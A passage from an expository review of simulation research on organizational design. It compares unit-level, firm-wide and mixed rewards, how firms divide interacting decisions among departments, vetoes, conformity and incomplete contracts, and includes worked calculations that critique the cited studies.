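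Their main real example of damaging low-level exploration is an unnamed American maker of industrial computers. When it gave department managers more freedom to innovate, they came up with many projects that senior managers rejected as unsuited to the company. Senior managers later made the departments cut their project lists by 33%, and the rate of new product introductions rose by 150%. This fits the simulation, but we would also expect it if the departments had simply been spreading their staff across too many projects.

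Central review can make it useful for departments to disrupt each other's work. Rivkin and Siggelkow gave firms a problem with two separate blocks of four decisions. When each department handled one block, a chief executive made no difference, because neither department's proposals affected the other. Firms that split each block evenly between the departments did better than those firms if they had a chief executive, and worst of all if they did not. Each department's changes led the other to abandon mediocre solutions, while the chief executive rejected combinations that lowered firm performance.

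Rivkin and Siggelkow compare this with Toyota's development of a new Celica. The styling department proposed a more exciting front panel, which forced manufacturing to reconsider its tooling, and manufacturing's suggestions then led to further design changes. The chief engineer and the general manager of manufacturing coordinated the exchange, which produced an innovative design that was easy to make. The comparison is loose, because the look of a panel and the cost of pressing it depend on each other, whereas the two blocks in the simulation do not.

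### Turbulent and complex environments

*Speed and Search* varies the turbulence of a firm's environment, or how much the landscape changes over time, and its complexity, or how densely the decisions interact. Siggelkow and Rivkin conclude that firms in turbulent environments need to improve quickly, firms in complex environments need to search broadly, and firms that face both need to balance speed and breadth.

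Speed matters in a turbulent environment because a firm may not have time to benefit from a better final position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each start at 64% of the best possible performance. The fast firm climbs steadily to 84% in 20 periods and stays there. The other firm searches more broadly and climbs steadily to 88% in 80 periods. It overtakes the fast firm after about 67 periods, but its total performance since the start doesn't catch up until period 190. If a shock returned both firms to 64% every 100 periods, the fast firm would always have the better average, although the broad searcher would be ahead just before each shock.

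In a stable, complex environment, the same broad searcher would eventually perform better, and its advantage would keep growing. If the landscape had only one peak, it would gain nothing from trying more combinations.

Firms that face both conditions can't rely on either the fastest design or the one that searches most broadly. The fastest design leaves them on a poor peak after every shock, and the broadest may still be moving away from good combinations when the next shock arrives. In their 2003 model, Rivkin and Siggelkow found that adding a feature that broadens search usually makes a stabilizing feature more valuable, which suggests combining the two. For example, a firm that keeps unit-level rewards to broaden its search may gain more from an active chief executive.

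The later paper *Hierarchical Structure and Search in Complex Organizations* describes a similar trade-off in earlier studies, where a central decision maker at the top could speed up problem-solving but possibly led to worse solutions than decentralized search. Its own simulations showed that a firm solves problems faster if one function leads and "anchors" the solution, and that the lowest level should make the local choices. This would give a firm some of the speed of central control without bringing every decision to the top.

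### Starting point, length of the run and errors of judgement

The decentralized firm's late lead depends on where it starts. In one experiment, Rivkin and Siggelkow varied how many switches separated firms from the best combination at the start. The integrated firm outperformed the decentralized one when only a few switches were needed. Chang and Harrington describe a similar experiment by Siggelkow and Levinthal, in which a shock moves firms away from the best combination. The centralized firm recovered better from small shocks, while a period of decentralization helped after large ones.

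A firm that starts close to the best combination is likely to climb straight to it, so broad search helps little and may lead the firm away. Unit-level rewards can draw a firm away even after it has reached the best combination. In roughly a quarter of fully connected landscapes with eight decisions, at least one department could raise its own result by leaving that combination. Turbulence therefore favours fast improvement over broad search most clearly when changes are frequent and small. Frequent large changes are harder to handle because the firm needs broad search but has little time for it.

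Rivkin and Siggelkow use starting distance to explain why two financial firms took different approaches to the internet. The fund company Vanguard already sold directly to customers and kept them informed by mail, so it could add online services without much reorganization. The broker Charles Schwab had to change far more, and in 1995 it set up a separate online unit with its own profit and loss. The unit introduced flat prices and new software, but the different prices and service levels under one brand confused customers, and Schwab brought the unit back into the main business in 1998. The explanation is plausible, but Rivkin and Siggelkow judged the starting distances after the events, so the two cases illustrate the result rather than test it.

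The length of the simulations seems less of a problem. Wall (2016), in *Organizational dynamics in adaptive distributed search processes*, ran a similar model with ten decisions and two departments. After 200 periods, firms that never changed their organization had reached about 94.6% of the best performance when the decisions formed two separate blocks, and 87.2% when all of them interacted. Another 800 periods added only 0.02 and 0.04 percentage points. These averages combine firms with different objectives and forms of coordination, so some of the decentralized firms may still have been changing their decisions.

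The simulation's 200 periods are harder to translate into real time. If departments considered one round of changes each month, the run would last almost 17 years. A firm's environment rarely stays the same for that long, so for many firms the early periods, when the integrated firm leads, may be the relevant ones.

In Rivkin and Siggelkow's model, all managers know exactly how a proposed change would affect the measure they use. In Wall's model, managers can make errors, which are larger when they judge the other department's results than their own. In one setting, the standard deviation of the error is 5% of the true value for a manager's own department and 20% for the other. Managers with a firm-wide reward have to use both estimates, while those with a unit-level reward need only the estimate for their own department. These errors should therefore reduce the speed advantage of a firm-wide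 reward.

Errors in evaluation may also broaden the search. Wall includes them to diversify search, because a firm on a local peak can mistake a harmful change for an improvement, leave the peak and later find a higher one. The errors in the model are large enough for this to happen often. For a chief executive judging a combination with a performance of 0.65, a 12.5% error amounts to about 0.08, while the performance of random combinations has a standard deviation of only 0.09. But Wall's firms change their objectives, coordination and accuracy in random combinations, so the experiments do not isolate how much errors help under each reward.

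Errors can also make a firm abandon a good combination. *Cautious Exploitation* deals with choices whose value a firm learns only from experience, such as how to organize product development. Even a very effective process sometimes produces a failure, so a firm has to persist with good alternatives as well as find them. When results are noisy, even an integrated firm might switch to a worse combination after a run of bad luck.

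## Can rewards make up for a wrong division of the problem?

A firm that has put decisions in the wrong units cannot simply move them if nobody knows which decisions belong together. Dosi and colleagues concluded from simulations that the choice of reward can limit the damage, and that unit-level rewards help because they set the units against each other.

### Five ways to divide twenty decisions

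The firms in Dosi and colleagues' experiments have 20 decisions in four true blocks, {1–5}, {6–10}, {11–15} and {16–20}. Each decision affects all five contributions in its own block and none elsewhere. In every period the computer picks a unit at random, the unit proposes a change to its own decisions, and the firm keeps the change if it raises the measure in use. They repeat the experiments on 200 landscapes with this pattern of interactions.

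The working decomposition differs between experiments. Each true block contains ten pairs of interacting decisions, for a total of 40. One way to judge a working decomposition is to count how many of these pairs it keeps inside a unit.

| Working decomposition | Units | Interacting pairs kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | four of five decisions | 40 |
| "Almost right" | five of four: {1–4}, {5–8} and so on | 20 |
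| "Wrong" | four of five: {19, 20, 1, 2, 3}, {4–8} and so on | 16 |
| Pairs | ten of two | 8 |
| Minimal | twenty of one | 0 |

(The published list for the "wrong" decomposition has a misprint, so the table assumes that the third unit has decisions 9 to 13.) By this count, the almost right decomposition catches only half of the interactions, though Dosi and colleagues describe it as catching most of them. The decomposition they call wrong catches almost as many.

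In the first experiments, units can change only one decision at a time, so the working decomposition affects only which results count as a unit's own. Under a firm-wide reward, it makes no difference, because every division of the work produces the same proposals and the firm judges them all by V.

With a correct decomposition, unit-level and firm-wide rewards coincide. If unit A controls n of the N decisions and no interaction crosses its boundary, a change by A leaves every other unit's contributions alone, so

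ΔV = (n/N) × ΔV_A.

The two changes always have the same sign, so A keeps the same proposals under either reward. The proof requires only that no interaction crosses the unit's boundary, so it also covers a unit that combines two whole blocks. A unit can therefore be larger than necessary without distorting its reward, but making it too small does distort the reward.

### What conflict adds to the search

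Under the firm-wide reward, average performance rises quickly and levels off by about period 100. Every firm is then on a local peak, and these landscapes have about 809 local peaks on average. Dosi, Faillo and colleagues later wrote in *Toward Formal Representations of Search Processes and Routines in Organizational Problem Solving* that this firm reaches a global optimum, but the original paper says only that it reaches a local one.

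With the minimal decomposition, each decision has its own manager, so the unit-level reward is the same as a single-decision reward. These firms sometimes accept changes that lower V, but they improve on average. After 1,000 periods, their performance is rising slightly and is, according to Dosi and colleagues, similar to that of firms with a firm-wide reward.

The levels are probably close because a block that settles should do about as well under either reward. A local peak in a block of five decisions is the best of six combinations and averages about 0.66 in performance. At a sticking point under single-decision rewards, each contribution is the better of two random draws, which averages 0.67. But about a third of blocks have no sticking point under single-decision rewards, and only about one landscape in five has a sticking point in all four blocks. In the other landscapes, some managers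 keep undoing each other's changes, and their blocks perform worse than settled ones. I therefore expect these firms to finish somewhat below those with a firm-wide reward.

Dosi and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that conflict between units can substitute for an accurate decomposition, because conflict can move the firm off poor peaks where a firm-wide reward would leave it. When the decomposition is correct, units cannot disturb one another, so this extra search disappears.

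With one-decision steps, a correctly divided firm with unit-level rewards would behave exactly like a firm with a firm-wide reward. The simulations therefore support a narrower claim, that a badly divided firm with unit-level rewards eventually performs about as well as a correctly divided one. The badly divided firm could reach the same level much sooner by adopting a firm-wide reward.

The disturbances that cause the extra search also cause cycling, and the firm may abandon a good combination as readily as a bad one.

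### When a unit can redesign all its decisions at once

Limiting units to changing one decision at a time understates the value of a correct decomposition, because a unit cannot make full use of its control over a whole block. Dosi and colleagues also consider units that can change any number of their own decisions together. A unit with exactly one true block then has only 32 combinations to compare, so it will eventually find the best one under either reward.

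We can work out what the other decompositions lose. The almost right decomposition puts decisions 1 to 4 in one unit and decision 5 in another. Under a firm-wide reward, the first true block is at a sticking point if its current setting beats the 15 alternatives that change only decisions 1 to 4 and the one that changes only decision 5. The current setting is then the best of 17 combinations, whereas the block's best setting is the best of all 32. Applying the same reasoning to every block gives the following averages.

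| Working decomposition | Sticking points, firm-wide reward | Their average performance | Average performance at a sticking point, unit-level rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Almost right | 30 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Wrong | 72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Pairs | 256 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Minimal | 809 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

A firm-wide reward clearly does not make up for a wrong division of the problem here. It leads each unit to judge its proposals by their effect on the whole firm, but it cannot make a unit propose a joint change that involves another unit's decisions. Splitting the true blocks of interacting decisions more finely increases the number of poor combinations at which the firm can stop.

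Unit-level rewards do slightly better in every misdivided firm that settles, which gives some support to the idea that conflict can help. Each of these firms has one sticking point on average, but many landscapes have none. With the almost right decomposition, only about three in ten landscapes have a sticking point in every block. Conflict can recover part of what the firm loses by splitting a block, but the firm often cannot keep that gain.

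A mismatch between plans and actions may also help a firm escape poor combinations of decisions. Dosi, Levinthal and Marengo (2002) separated plans from actions in *The Uneasy Organizational Matching Between Distribution of Knowledge, Division of Labor*. Management chooses a target for 15 decisions, and units earn the highest reward for matching their part of it. Management keeps a new target if the units' resulting actions perform at least as well as before, but it never learns the value of the target itself.

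Management found the best combination when it planned in the three true blocks of five decisions and gave every decision to a separate unit. Five-decision units did worse, even though they matched the true blocks, because each had to find one combination out of 32 with no reward for getting closer. Management therefore rejected some good targets after seeing units carry them out poorly. However, Dosi, Levinthal and Marengo argue that if management is wrong about the blocks, such failures of execution can keep the firm from settling on a poor plan. In this model, the blocks used for planning have to be correct, but the work can be divided much more finely.

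### Giving one unit a veto

To stop the cycling, Dosi and colleagues gave one unit the kind of veto that could protect the best combination in the six-decision example. The veto is useless under a firm-wide reward because all units then judge a change by the same measure.

The rule works because every accepted change in the veto holder's true block must raise the holder's result. Since that result only rises, as V does under a firm-wide reward, the block cannot return to an earlier combination. The drawback is that the whole block now adjusts to suit one unit. Changes in the other true blocks cannot affect the veto holder, so it has no reason to veto them, and those blocks can go on cycling.

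In the simulation, the firm divided its 20 decisions into pairs, while the true blocks had five decisions each. Dosi and colleagues report that the veto generally reduced the variability of unit-level and single-decision rewards and helped firms keep good solutions. The effect was stronger in a simpler landscape with ten true blocks of two, where each decision had its own manager. They report that unit-level rewards with a veto could outperform a firm-wide reward in that landscape. According to them, the veto works well only when the working decomposition is finer than the true one and the true blocks are not too complex.

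The simpler landscape is small enough to check by calculation, and the result does not seem to follow from the rule as the paper describes it. Under a firm-wide reward, a pair of decisions reaches the best of its four combinations five times in six, and its average performance is 0.69. Under unit-level rewards without a veto, seven in eight pairs settle and average 0.67, while the rest cycle and average 0.50, for an overall average of 0.65.

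A veto held by one of the 20 managers can protect only that manager's own pair. Even if it always led that pair to its best combination, the firm's performance would rise by less than 0.01. Giving a veto to one manager in every pair would end all the cycles, but it would also block many helpful changes, and average performance would be about 0.64. The reported advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, since 200 landscapes contain 2,000 such pairs, but it may depend on a detail of the program that the paper leaves out. Until someone reproduces the result, I would treat the veto as a way to stop a firm from cycling, not as a way to beat a firm-wide reward.

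In later models, a manager above the units can intervene. *The formalization of organizational capabilities and learning* (Dosi, Faillo and colleagues, 2017) describes one by Dosi and Marengo in which the manager and the units each have their own ranking of the possible combinations of decisions, and any of these rankings may be wrong. The manager can restore the previous combination or impose a preferred one. Without intervention, the units fail to coordinate and performance is low. Moderate intervention raises performance, but full control lowers it again because the units stop exploring and the firm just follows the manager's ranking.

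The best amount of control depends on how much the manager knows. A manager who ranks every combination correctly should overrule every decision that departs from that ranking. One who knows more than the units but still makes mistakes does best by leaving decisions with many units and intervening moderately. In this model, if the units learn to adopt the manager's ranking, the firm explores less and the manager learns less about which combinations work, so the manager's mistakes can persist.

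### Why not make the units larger?

Larger units seem safer when a firm is unsure of the true blocks, because they keep more interactions inside a boundary and so improve both the unit's reward and its search. Dosi and colleagues summarize simulations by Ethiraj and Levinthal that partly support this. When firms searched only by small changes, units that were too large did less harm in the long run than units that were too small. Small units did better when firms improved only by recombining whole modules, since replacing a large module changes many decisions at once and some of those changes are likely to be bad. When firms used both methods, units that were too large again did less harm.

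Ethiraj and Levinthal also let managers split, merge and rearrange departments to search for the true structure. The managers always found it when influence between departments ran in only one direction. When influence ran both ways, they never reached a stable structure, and with many such links the firms kept most of their initial variety. Reorganization was least reliable where departments influenced each other most, which is also where a wrong division causes the most conflict.

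Larger units also cost more to supervise. In another version of their model, Dosi and colleagues assume that staff dislike change and that managers can supervise routine work more cheaply than new work. A principal, who keeps the firm's profit, decides which changes to accept. If each unit has s decisions and the firm changes m decisions in a period, profit is

Π = V − c·s² − c·m²,

where c is 0.01 in the simulations. The first cost is for supervising existing work and the second for making staff do something new.

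Firms with the correct decomposition earned lower profits than firms with smaller units. They also performed worse before costs, although only they had units that could each optimize a whole block. Firms with large units in the wrong places could do extremely badly.

The size of the costs explains much of this. Supervising existing work costs 0.25 with the correct decomposition but only 0.01 with the minimal one. This cost reduces profit but doesn't affect which changes the principal accepts. The cost of new work does, because a change of one decision must raise V by more than 0.01, a change of three by more than 0.09, and a change of five by more than 0.25. A block supplies only a quarter of V, so moving it from an average combination to the best one would raise V by about 0.065. Changes of three or more decisions therefore almost never raise V enough to be accepted, and they make up 16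 of the 31 changes available to a five-decision unit. The principal pays for large units but rejects most of the joint changes that would make them useful. If c were 0.001, a five-decision change would need to raise V by only 0.025, and the ranking might well be different.

It is also unclear how many runs support this result. The text introduces the graphs as a typical simulation, but their captions describe averages over 200 repetitions. The performance of local peaks varies by about 0.04 from one landscape to another, so a single run could easily rank two similar decompositions in the wrong order. The earlier experiments are better supported because the paper prints averages over 200 landscapes next to the single runs that illustrate them.

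On a harder problem with two true blocks of ten, Dosi and colleagues compare staff who need costly supervision with "angels", who cooperate without any. The angels work in units of the correct size but with the wrong membership, while the supervised staff work in pairs. The supervised firm does better, which shows that good motives may not make up for a bad division of the work. But because the two firms differ in unit size as well as in motives, the comparison does not show that the same firm would do better with less cooperative staff.

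### Cooperation and coordination

Interdependent units can fail in two ways even when each does its own work well. A cooperation problem arises when people know what would help the whole but have a reason not to do it, as when Andersen's audit partners held back referrals. A coordination problem arises when people want to help but cannot predict each other's actions well enough to adjust their own. A firm-wide bonus at Sony might have made both divisions want a common approach to digital music, but it would not have given the engineers information about which copy protection the record label was about to adopt.

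Kretschmer and Puranam (2008), in *Integration Through Incentives Within Differentiated Organizations*, formally analyse what happens when a firm treats the second problem as if it were the first. They start from the premise that specialization makes units different from one another (differentiation) and gives the firm something to gain from joining their work together (integration). The firm can offer incentives to collaborate, but the differences between units make collaboration harder.

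Kretschmer and Puranam's main result is that a firm that offers these incentives but ignores the difficulty can perform worse than one that ignores the gains from integration and lets its units work separately. They apply this result to relations between divisions and to the integration of merged companies.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two divisions each earn 10 by working alone, for a total of 20. If they move some staff to a joint product, each earns only 6 from its own work, but the product earns 14 if the two halves fit together and nothing if they don't. Successful collaboration brings the total to 26. If the halves fit with probability q, the expected total is

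12 + 14q,

which exceeds 20 only when q is above 57%. If the divisions use different methods and q is 40%, collaboration earns 17.6 on average. A bonus for joint projects would then reduce the firm's earnings, however willingly the divisions responded. Suppose that spending 2 on shared specifications would raise q to 90%. The expected total would be 22.6, and rewarding collaboration would now make sense.

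A reward for total earnings would be safer than a bonus for joint projects, but only if the managers knew q. Managers who knew that q was 40% would work separately, and the firm would keep its 20. Managers who assumed that the halves would fit would go ahead with the joint project under either reward.

Kretschmer and Puranam cite Dosi and colleagues, and the two papers do not conflict. Kretschmer and Puranam's warning applies where units act together without knowing how their actions will combine. In Dosi and colleagues' simulations, one unit moves at a time and sees exactly how its proposal would affect V, so this kind of coordination failure cannot occur and a firm-wide reward can never take the firm below its starting point. Both papers reject the idea that aligned rewards are enough, but Dosi and colleagues worry that units with a common goal may stop searching too soon, while Kretschmer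 and Puranam worry that such units may attempt something they cannot carry out.

The remedies differ too. Kretschmer and Puranam's result gives a firm a reason to solve its coordination problems before it rewards collaboration, and to leave units separate if it can't solve them. The result doesn't suggest that conflict between units will lead to better combinations.

Their warning weakens the case for using a firm-wide reward in place of a correct decomposition. In the 20-decision problem, a unit can judge every change from its own results if the decomposition is correct. A single switch alters an average of two contributions in other units under the almost right decomposition, and four under the minimal one. The worse the division, the more each unit must know about the others before a firm-wide reward can guide it. Unit-level rewards don't require this knowledge, which is their real advantage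 in a misdivided firm. However, the firm still needs a way to keep a good combination of decisions when the units' own interests would lead them away from it.

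## Mixing unit and firm-wide performance in one reward

A firm can also pay each unit partly on its own results and partly on those of the firm:

U = w × V_own + (1 − w) × V

V_own is the average contribution of the unit's own decisions, V is firm performance, and w is the own-unit weight. The reward is unit-level when w is 1 and firm-wide when w is 0. Designers who train teams of AI agents can mix individual and shared rewards in the same way.

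Several simulation papers use the average result of the other units as the second term, instead of V. Their weights look similar but mean something different, because V already includes the unit's own results. If such a paper puts a weight a on own results, and the unit makes a share s of the firm's decisions, the equivalent own-unit weight is

w = (a − s) / (1 − s).

| Weight on own results, a | Equivalent w, four equal units | Equivalent w, five equal units |
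|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | −0.27 | −0.19 |

With four equal units, a reward that puts 25% of the weight on a unit's own results and 75% on the other units' results is the same as the firm-wide reward. If the weight on its own results is below 25%, w is negative, and the unit would accept some changes that reduce its own results by more than they improve the other units' combined results.

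### The acceptance threshold

Suppose a change raises a unit's own average by g but lowers firm performance by ℓ. The unit's reward changes by wg − (1 − w)ℓ, so the unit accepts the change only if

w > ℓ / (g + ℓ).

The same threshold applies to the reverse change, in which the unit loses g and the firm gains ℓ. The unit makes that change only if w is below the threshold. The threshold therefore determines both whether a unit accepts the harmful change and whether it refuses the helpful one.

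In the six-decision example, unit B wants to switch decision 3 off at 001000, which would raise its average by 0.0425 but lower firm performance by 0.0267. B leaves the decision alone if its own-unit weight is below a threshold of 0.0267/(0.0425 + 0.0267), or about 0.39. The units misjudge two other switches. For B's switch of decision 3 at 111000, the threshold is about 0.36. Unit A refuses to switch decision 2 on at 001000 unless its own-unit weight is below 0.125, because the firm would gain only 0.01 while A's average would fall by 0.07.

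The table shows where the firm can stop if both units have the same weight and decisions 4 to 6 stay at 0.

| Own-unit weight | Sticking points, with firm performance |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | 111000 (0.680) |
| 0.125 to 0.36 | 111000 (0.680), 001000 (0.665) |
| 0.36 to 0.39 | 001000 (0.665), 110000 (0.655) |
| Above 0.39 | 110000 (0.655), 000000 (0.638) |

Small changes to the bonus formula often don't change decisions here. A weight of 0.1 on unit performance leads to the same decisions as a pure firm-wide reward, and a weight of 0.4 leads to the same decisions as a pure unit-level reward. No weight in between improves on the firm-wide reward, though a firm that started at 000000 would get as far as 001000 with a weight of 0.3.

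The threshold also depends on the size of the unit. If a change costs the rest of the firm r times as much in total as the unit gains, the threshold is

(r − 1) / (r − 1 + 1/s).

If a change costs the other units twice what one unit gains, a unit with half of the firm's decisions rejects it whenever the weight on its own performance is below 0.33, but a unit with a tenth of them rejects it only when that weight is below 0.09. The small unit's gain is averaged over few decisions, so it raises the unit's own average a lot, while the damage is averaged over the whole firm. A company that gives every department the same 50/50 bonus therefore gives its small departments a much stronger reason to ignore their effects on other departments.

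### Larger landscapes

In a fully connected landscape, a change by one department gives every decision in the firm a new random contribution to performance. Suppose the firm has M equal departments, and each department's reward puts weight w on its own performance and 1 − w on firm performance, measured as the average across departments. If the firm starts from a random combination of decisions, the share of accepted changes that lower firm performance is approximately arctan(w√(M − 1))/180°.

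| Own-unit weight | Harmful share, two departments | Harmful share, five departments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 35% |

Once two departments have both reached a result of 0.65, the harmful share is more than four in ten at a weight of 0.5 and about seven in ten under a unit-level reward.

A mixed reward also gives an intermediate number of sticking points. With two departments of four fully connected decisions each, a weight of 0.5 gives about 20 on average, compared with 28 under a firm-wide reward and 10 under unit-level rewards. Firm performance at these points averages 0.66, which is also between the averages for the other two rewards. In these figures, a mixture gives up some of the speed of one reward and some of the breadth of the other.

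### Varying the weight with fixed departments

Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Interactions between social norms and incentive mechanisms in organizations*, varied the weight on a department's own results while keeping each department responsible for the same decisions. The weight was 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, with the remainder on the average result of the other departments, so a weight of 0.25 gave the firm-wide reward. Each simulated firm had four departments and 16 decisions. In each period, every department considered switching one decision, assuming the others would change nothing. The researchers ran each scenario 300 times and added up how far the firm fell short of its best possible performance over each run.

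The weight on other departments' results made no difference when each decision interacted only with the three others in its own department. When each decision interacted with just one other decision in its department and one in another, increasing that weight improved performance. The second case has fewer interactions than the first, so the improvement depended on interactions crossing department boundaries. The benefit grew with the number of interactions between departments and was largest when all 16 decisions interacted.

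Khodzhimatov and colleagues measure performance over the whole run, so a department that starts badly under unit-level rewards can have a worse total even if it finishes slightly ahead. Their finding is therefore compatible with the simulations in which decentralized firms eventually overtake integrated ones on fully connected landscapes. They also had four departments changing decisions at once rather than two, which gives each department more neighbours to disrupt.

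### When departments can trade decisions

In the models so far, departments keep the decisions they are assigned. Leitner (2021), in *On the Role of Incentives in Evolutionary Approaches to Organizational Design*, let departments trade them. Five departments shared 15 decisions, and none could hold more than five. Every 25 periods, each department offered one of its decisions for the others to bid on, and the highest bidder took it over and paid roughly the second-highest bid.

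The departments traded decisions by one of two rules. Short-sighted departments gave up the decision with the lowest current contribution and bid for those with high contributions. Long-sighted departments tried to collect interdependent decisions. They identified these by watching whether switching one decision changed the contribution of another, although changes elsewhere in the firm could mislead them.

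Leitner compared three rewards over 500 periods and 800 runs. The individualistic reward depended only on a department's own results, the balanced reward gave equal weight to its own results and the others', and the altruistic reward put 25% of the weight on its own results and 75% on the others'. With five equal departments, the altruistic reward is almost the same as a firm-wide reward, and the balanced reward is equivalent to a mix that puts a weight of only 0.38 on the department's own results and the rest on firm-wide results.

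Under the individualistic reward, firms performed best with a fixed allocation that matched the interactions as closely as possible. Trading slowed their improvement and left them with lower performance, and short-sighted trading did the most harm when the decisions could not be separated into blocks. Firms that traded performed as well as those with the fixed allocation under the balanced reward, and those that traded short-sightedly outperformed them under the altruistic reward.

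More surprisingly, the altruistic reward also helped when the decisions formed five separate blocks of three. If each department had held one block, the weight could not have made a difference. But the departments that traded began with a random allocation, so most of them held pieces of several blocks. The altruistic reward was making up for this poor division of the work, even though giving each department one block was possible.

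In *Designing organizations for bottom-up task allocation*, Leitner (2023) varied the weight from 0.05 to 1 in much finer steps of 0.05 and tested eight patterns of interaction. The departments could trade every 5, 15, 25 or 35 periods, or never. The broad result was again that short-sighted trading was the best of the three arrangements when rewards were altruistic and the worst when they were individualistic, with the order changing at intermediate weights. But the weight now had little effect when the decisions formed separate or almost separate blocks.

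The starting allocation probably explains much of this difference. In the later model, department 1 began with decisions 1 to 3, department 2 with decisions 4 to 6, and so on, which is the right division for the small separate blocks. Many firms would have settled on good combinations before trading began to break up the blocks. The later runs were also shorter, at 200 periods, and the reported curves average over the different trading intervals. The two results are compatible if, for separable problems, the weight matters only to the extent that departments hold the wrong decisions.

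It is harder to explain why short-sighted trading beats a sensible fixed allocation. Leitner compares the trading to job rotation, in which departments eventually find the tasks they do best. But no department in the model can be better suited to a task than another, because a decision's contribution depends on how the firm sets it and the decisions it interacts with, not on which department sets it.

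A likelier explanation is that trading changes how the firm searches. Short-sighted departments kept exchanging about four decisions every round, whereas long-sighted ones had almost stopped after seven rounds. Each exchange changes which results count as a department's own, so some department may now want to leave a combination that every department wanted to keep before the trade. If the own-unit weight is small, departments reject changes that would lower firm-wide performance by much, and the firm can leave a poor peak without falling far. Giving every department the exact firm-wide reward would test this explanation. A firm on a local peak would then stay there however much its departments traded, and the advantage should shrink.

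Because of trading, a fixed formula also gives departments different own-unit weights. A department with one of the 15 decisions and 25% of its reward based on its own results has an own-unit weight of about 0.20. If it grows to five decisions, the weight falls to −0.13. The smallest departments therefore favor their own results while the largest favor those of other departments, so the simulations do not quite compare one weight with another.

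### Rewards that depend on something else

A manager's objective can also include more than the firm's results. In the 2021 model by Khodzhimatov and colleagues, managers also wanted to do what their peers did. Each department had two decisions specific to it and two, such as management style, that every department faced. Each manager saw how two neighbours had handled the shared decisions, remembered this for 20 periods, and gave conformity a weight of 0, 0.3 or 0.5 against pay.

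Conformity lowered performance, since managers sometimes gave up a better choice to fit in. The loss was smaller when many interactions crossed between departments, and almost disappeared when all decisions interacted. Khodzhimatov and colleagues suggest that shared habits help coordinate managers who cannot solve such a problem alone. They recommend unit-level rewards for simpler problems where norms are strong. Their results give this little support, however, because rewarding managers for other departments' performance helped even at the lowest level of cross-department interaction.

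The later model in *Conformity* reaches a more favourable conclusion. It describes a chain of five similar units, such as shops or hotels, whose managers give equal weight to their own unit's performance and to matching their peers. When the units did not affect one another, autonomous managers reached 92% of the best possible performance without conformity, and 95% with conformity when each unit passed its practices to the next in a circle. The similarity of their choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.76 when all the managers followed one central unit, compared with 0.74 in firms run by headquarters.

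The two models differ mainly in how alike the units' problems are, with a correlation between the units' landscapes of 0.3 in the earlier model and 0.9 in the later one. A practice that works in one hotel will probably work in the next, so copying spreads good solutions. A sales department gains less from copying the accounts department. Khodzhimatov and colleagues had already found that conformity was no longer harmful when the landscapes were more alike. But even for units with similar problems, conformity raised similarity from 0.20 to at most 0.65 when their decisions interacted. This was less than headquarters achieved, because a copied practice could lose its value once both units used it.

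Neither kind of conformity replaces weight on firm performance in a manager's reward, because a manager who copies a neighbour ignores how the copied choice affects the neighbour's results.

A contract can also leave out some of a unit's own results, often because nobody can measure them well. This harms performance when departments are independent. In simulated firms with 12 decisions and four departments, each paid on its own three results, the decisions formed separate blocks. These firms reached the best combination of decisions in about 61% of runs with complete contracts, but in less than 2% when each contract left out one result.

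When each result also depended on five decisions in other departments, leaving one of the three results out of the contract raised final performance by about 7.5 percentage points. Under complete contracts, the departments kept reacting to one another, and the firm changed more than two of its 12 decisions per period on average. With one result left out, a department no longer reacted when another department's change damaged that result, and the firm changed a decision only about once in 14 periods. Leaving out two results was always worse than leaving out one, because the departments had too little reason to look for improvements.

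This gain comes from reducing conflict in a firm with purely unit-level rewards. The experiments did not include a firm-wide reward, which would also have reduced the conflict, but without making managers indifferent to part of their own work. Charging managers for the effort of each change had a similar effect when contracts were complete and the departments were closely linked.

### A mismatch of time horizons

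The managers in a firm may also disagree about when results count. In Blanco-Fernández's simulations, department heads had an own-unit weight of 1, while the chief executive's pay depended on firm performance and weighted later periods more heavily. The chief executive looked ahead one period, ten periods, or the whole run of 100. Firms did best when the chief executive looked no further ahead than the department heads.

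| Pattern of interactions | Final performance, 1 period | 10 periods | 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks of four | 97.0% | 90.9% | 89.9% |
| Five random partners for each decision | 91.4% | 82.4% | 81.3% |

These are percentages of the best possible performance when department heads keep their posts throughout. The differences in average performance over the run are even larger. With random partners, that average was 86.7% for the shortest horizon and 70.2% for the longest.

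In the first row, departments are in separate blocks and cannot harm one another, so the loss of about seven points must come from the chief executive's choices, not from conflict over whose results count. A chief executive with a long horizon has to predict what department heads will propose in later periods, and these predictions become less reliable the further ahead they are. In the last ten periods, when few periods remained to predict, firms with long horizons improved quickly.

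The result is therefore weak evidence against long-term pay in real firms. On a fixed landscape, a combination that performs well now will perform just as well later, so a far-sighted chief executive has little to gain by accepting a lower result today. Such a model leaves out choices like spending money on research this year to sell a product in five years. The simulation does show that matching incentives can matter less than good information. Replacing the department heads every period, which brought in more varied proposals, cut the final gap between the shortest and longest horizons from 7.1 points to 0.8 when the blocks were separate, but it did not help when each decision interacted with five others chosen at random.

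### Is there a best weight?

The case for a mixture is weak unless performance is measured with error. With perfect information, a firm that wants to improve quickly should set the weight on a unit's own performance to 0, and one that wants its departments to disturb each other should set it high.

In simulations of two departments with five decisions each, managers learned their results from an accounting department that could make mistakes. When neither department's decisions affected the other's results, the firm-wide and unit-level rewards did equally well with accurate accounts, but the unit-level reward did better with inaccurate ones. When each result depended on one or two decisions in the other department, which reward did better depended on the size of the errors. With three or more, the firm-wide reward did better at every level of error tested, although its lead shrank as the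 errors grew. The choice of reward mattered much less when a central office reviewed the departments' proposals. Bushman, Indjejikian and Smith had similarly concluded, in a study of managers' bonuses, that closer links between units favour firm-wide measures.

A short calculation shows why, and when a mixture is best. Suppose department A makes a change that alters its own result by a random amount with variance s_A², and department B's result by an independent amount with variance s_B². The accountants measure each effect with an error of variance e². If all these quantities are normally distributed, the best estimate of the total effect multiplies each measured change by its reliability, s²/(s² + e²). A reward that makes A judge changes as well as possible should therefore give B's result a weight of

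m = [s_B²/(s_B² + e²)] / [s_A²/(s_A² + e²)]

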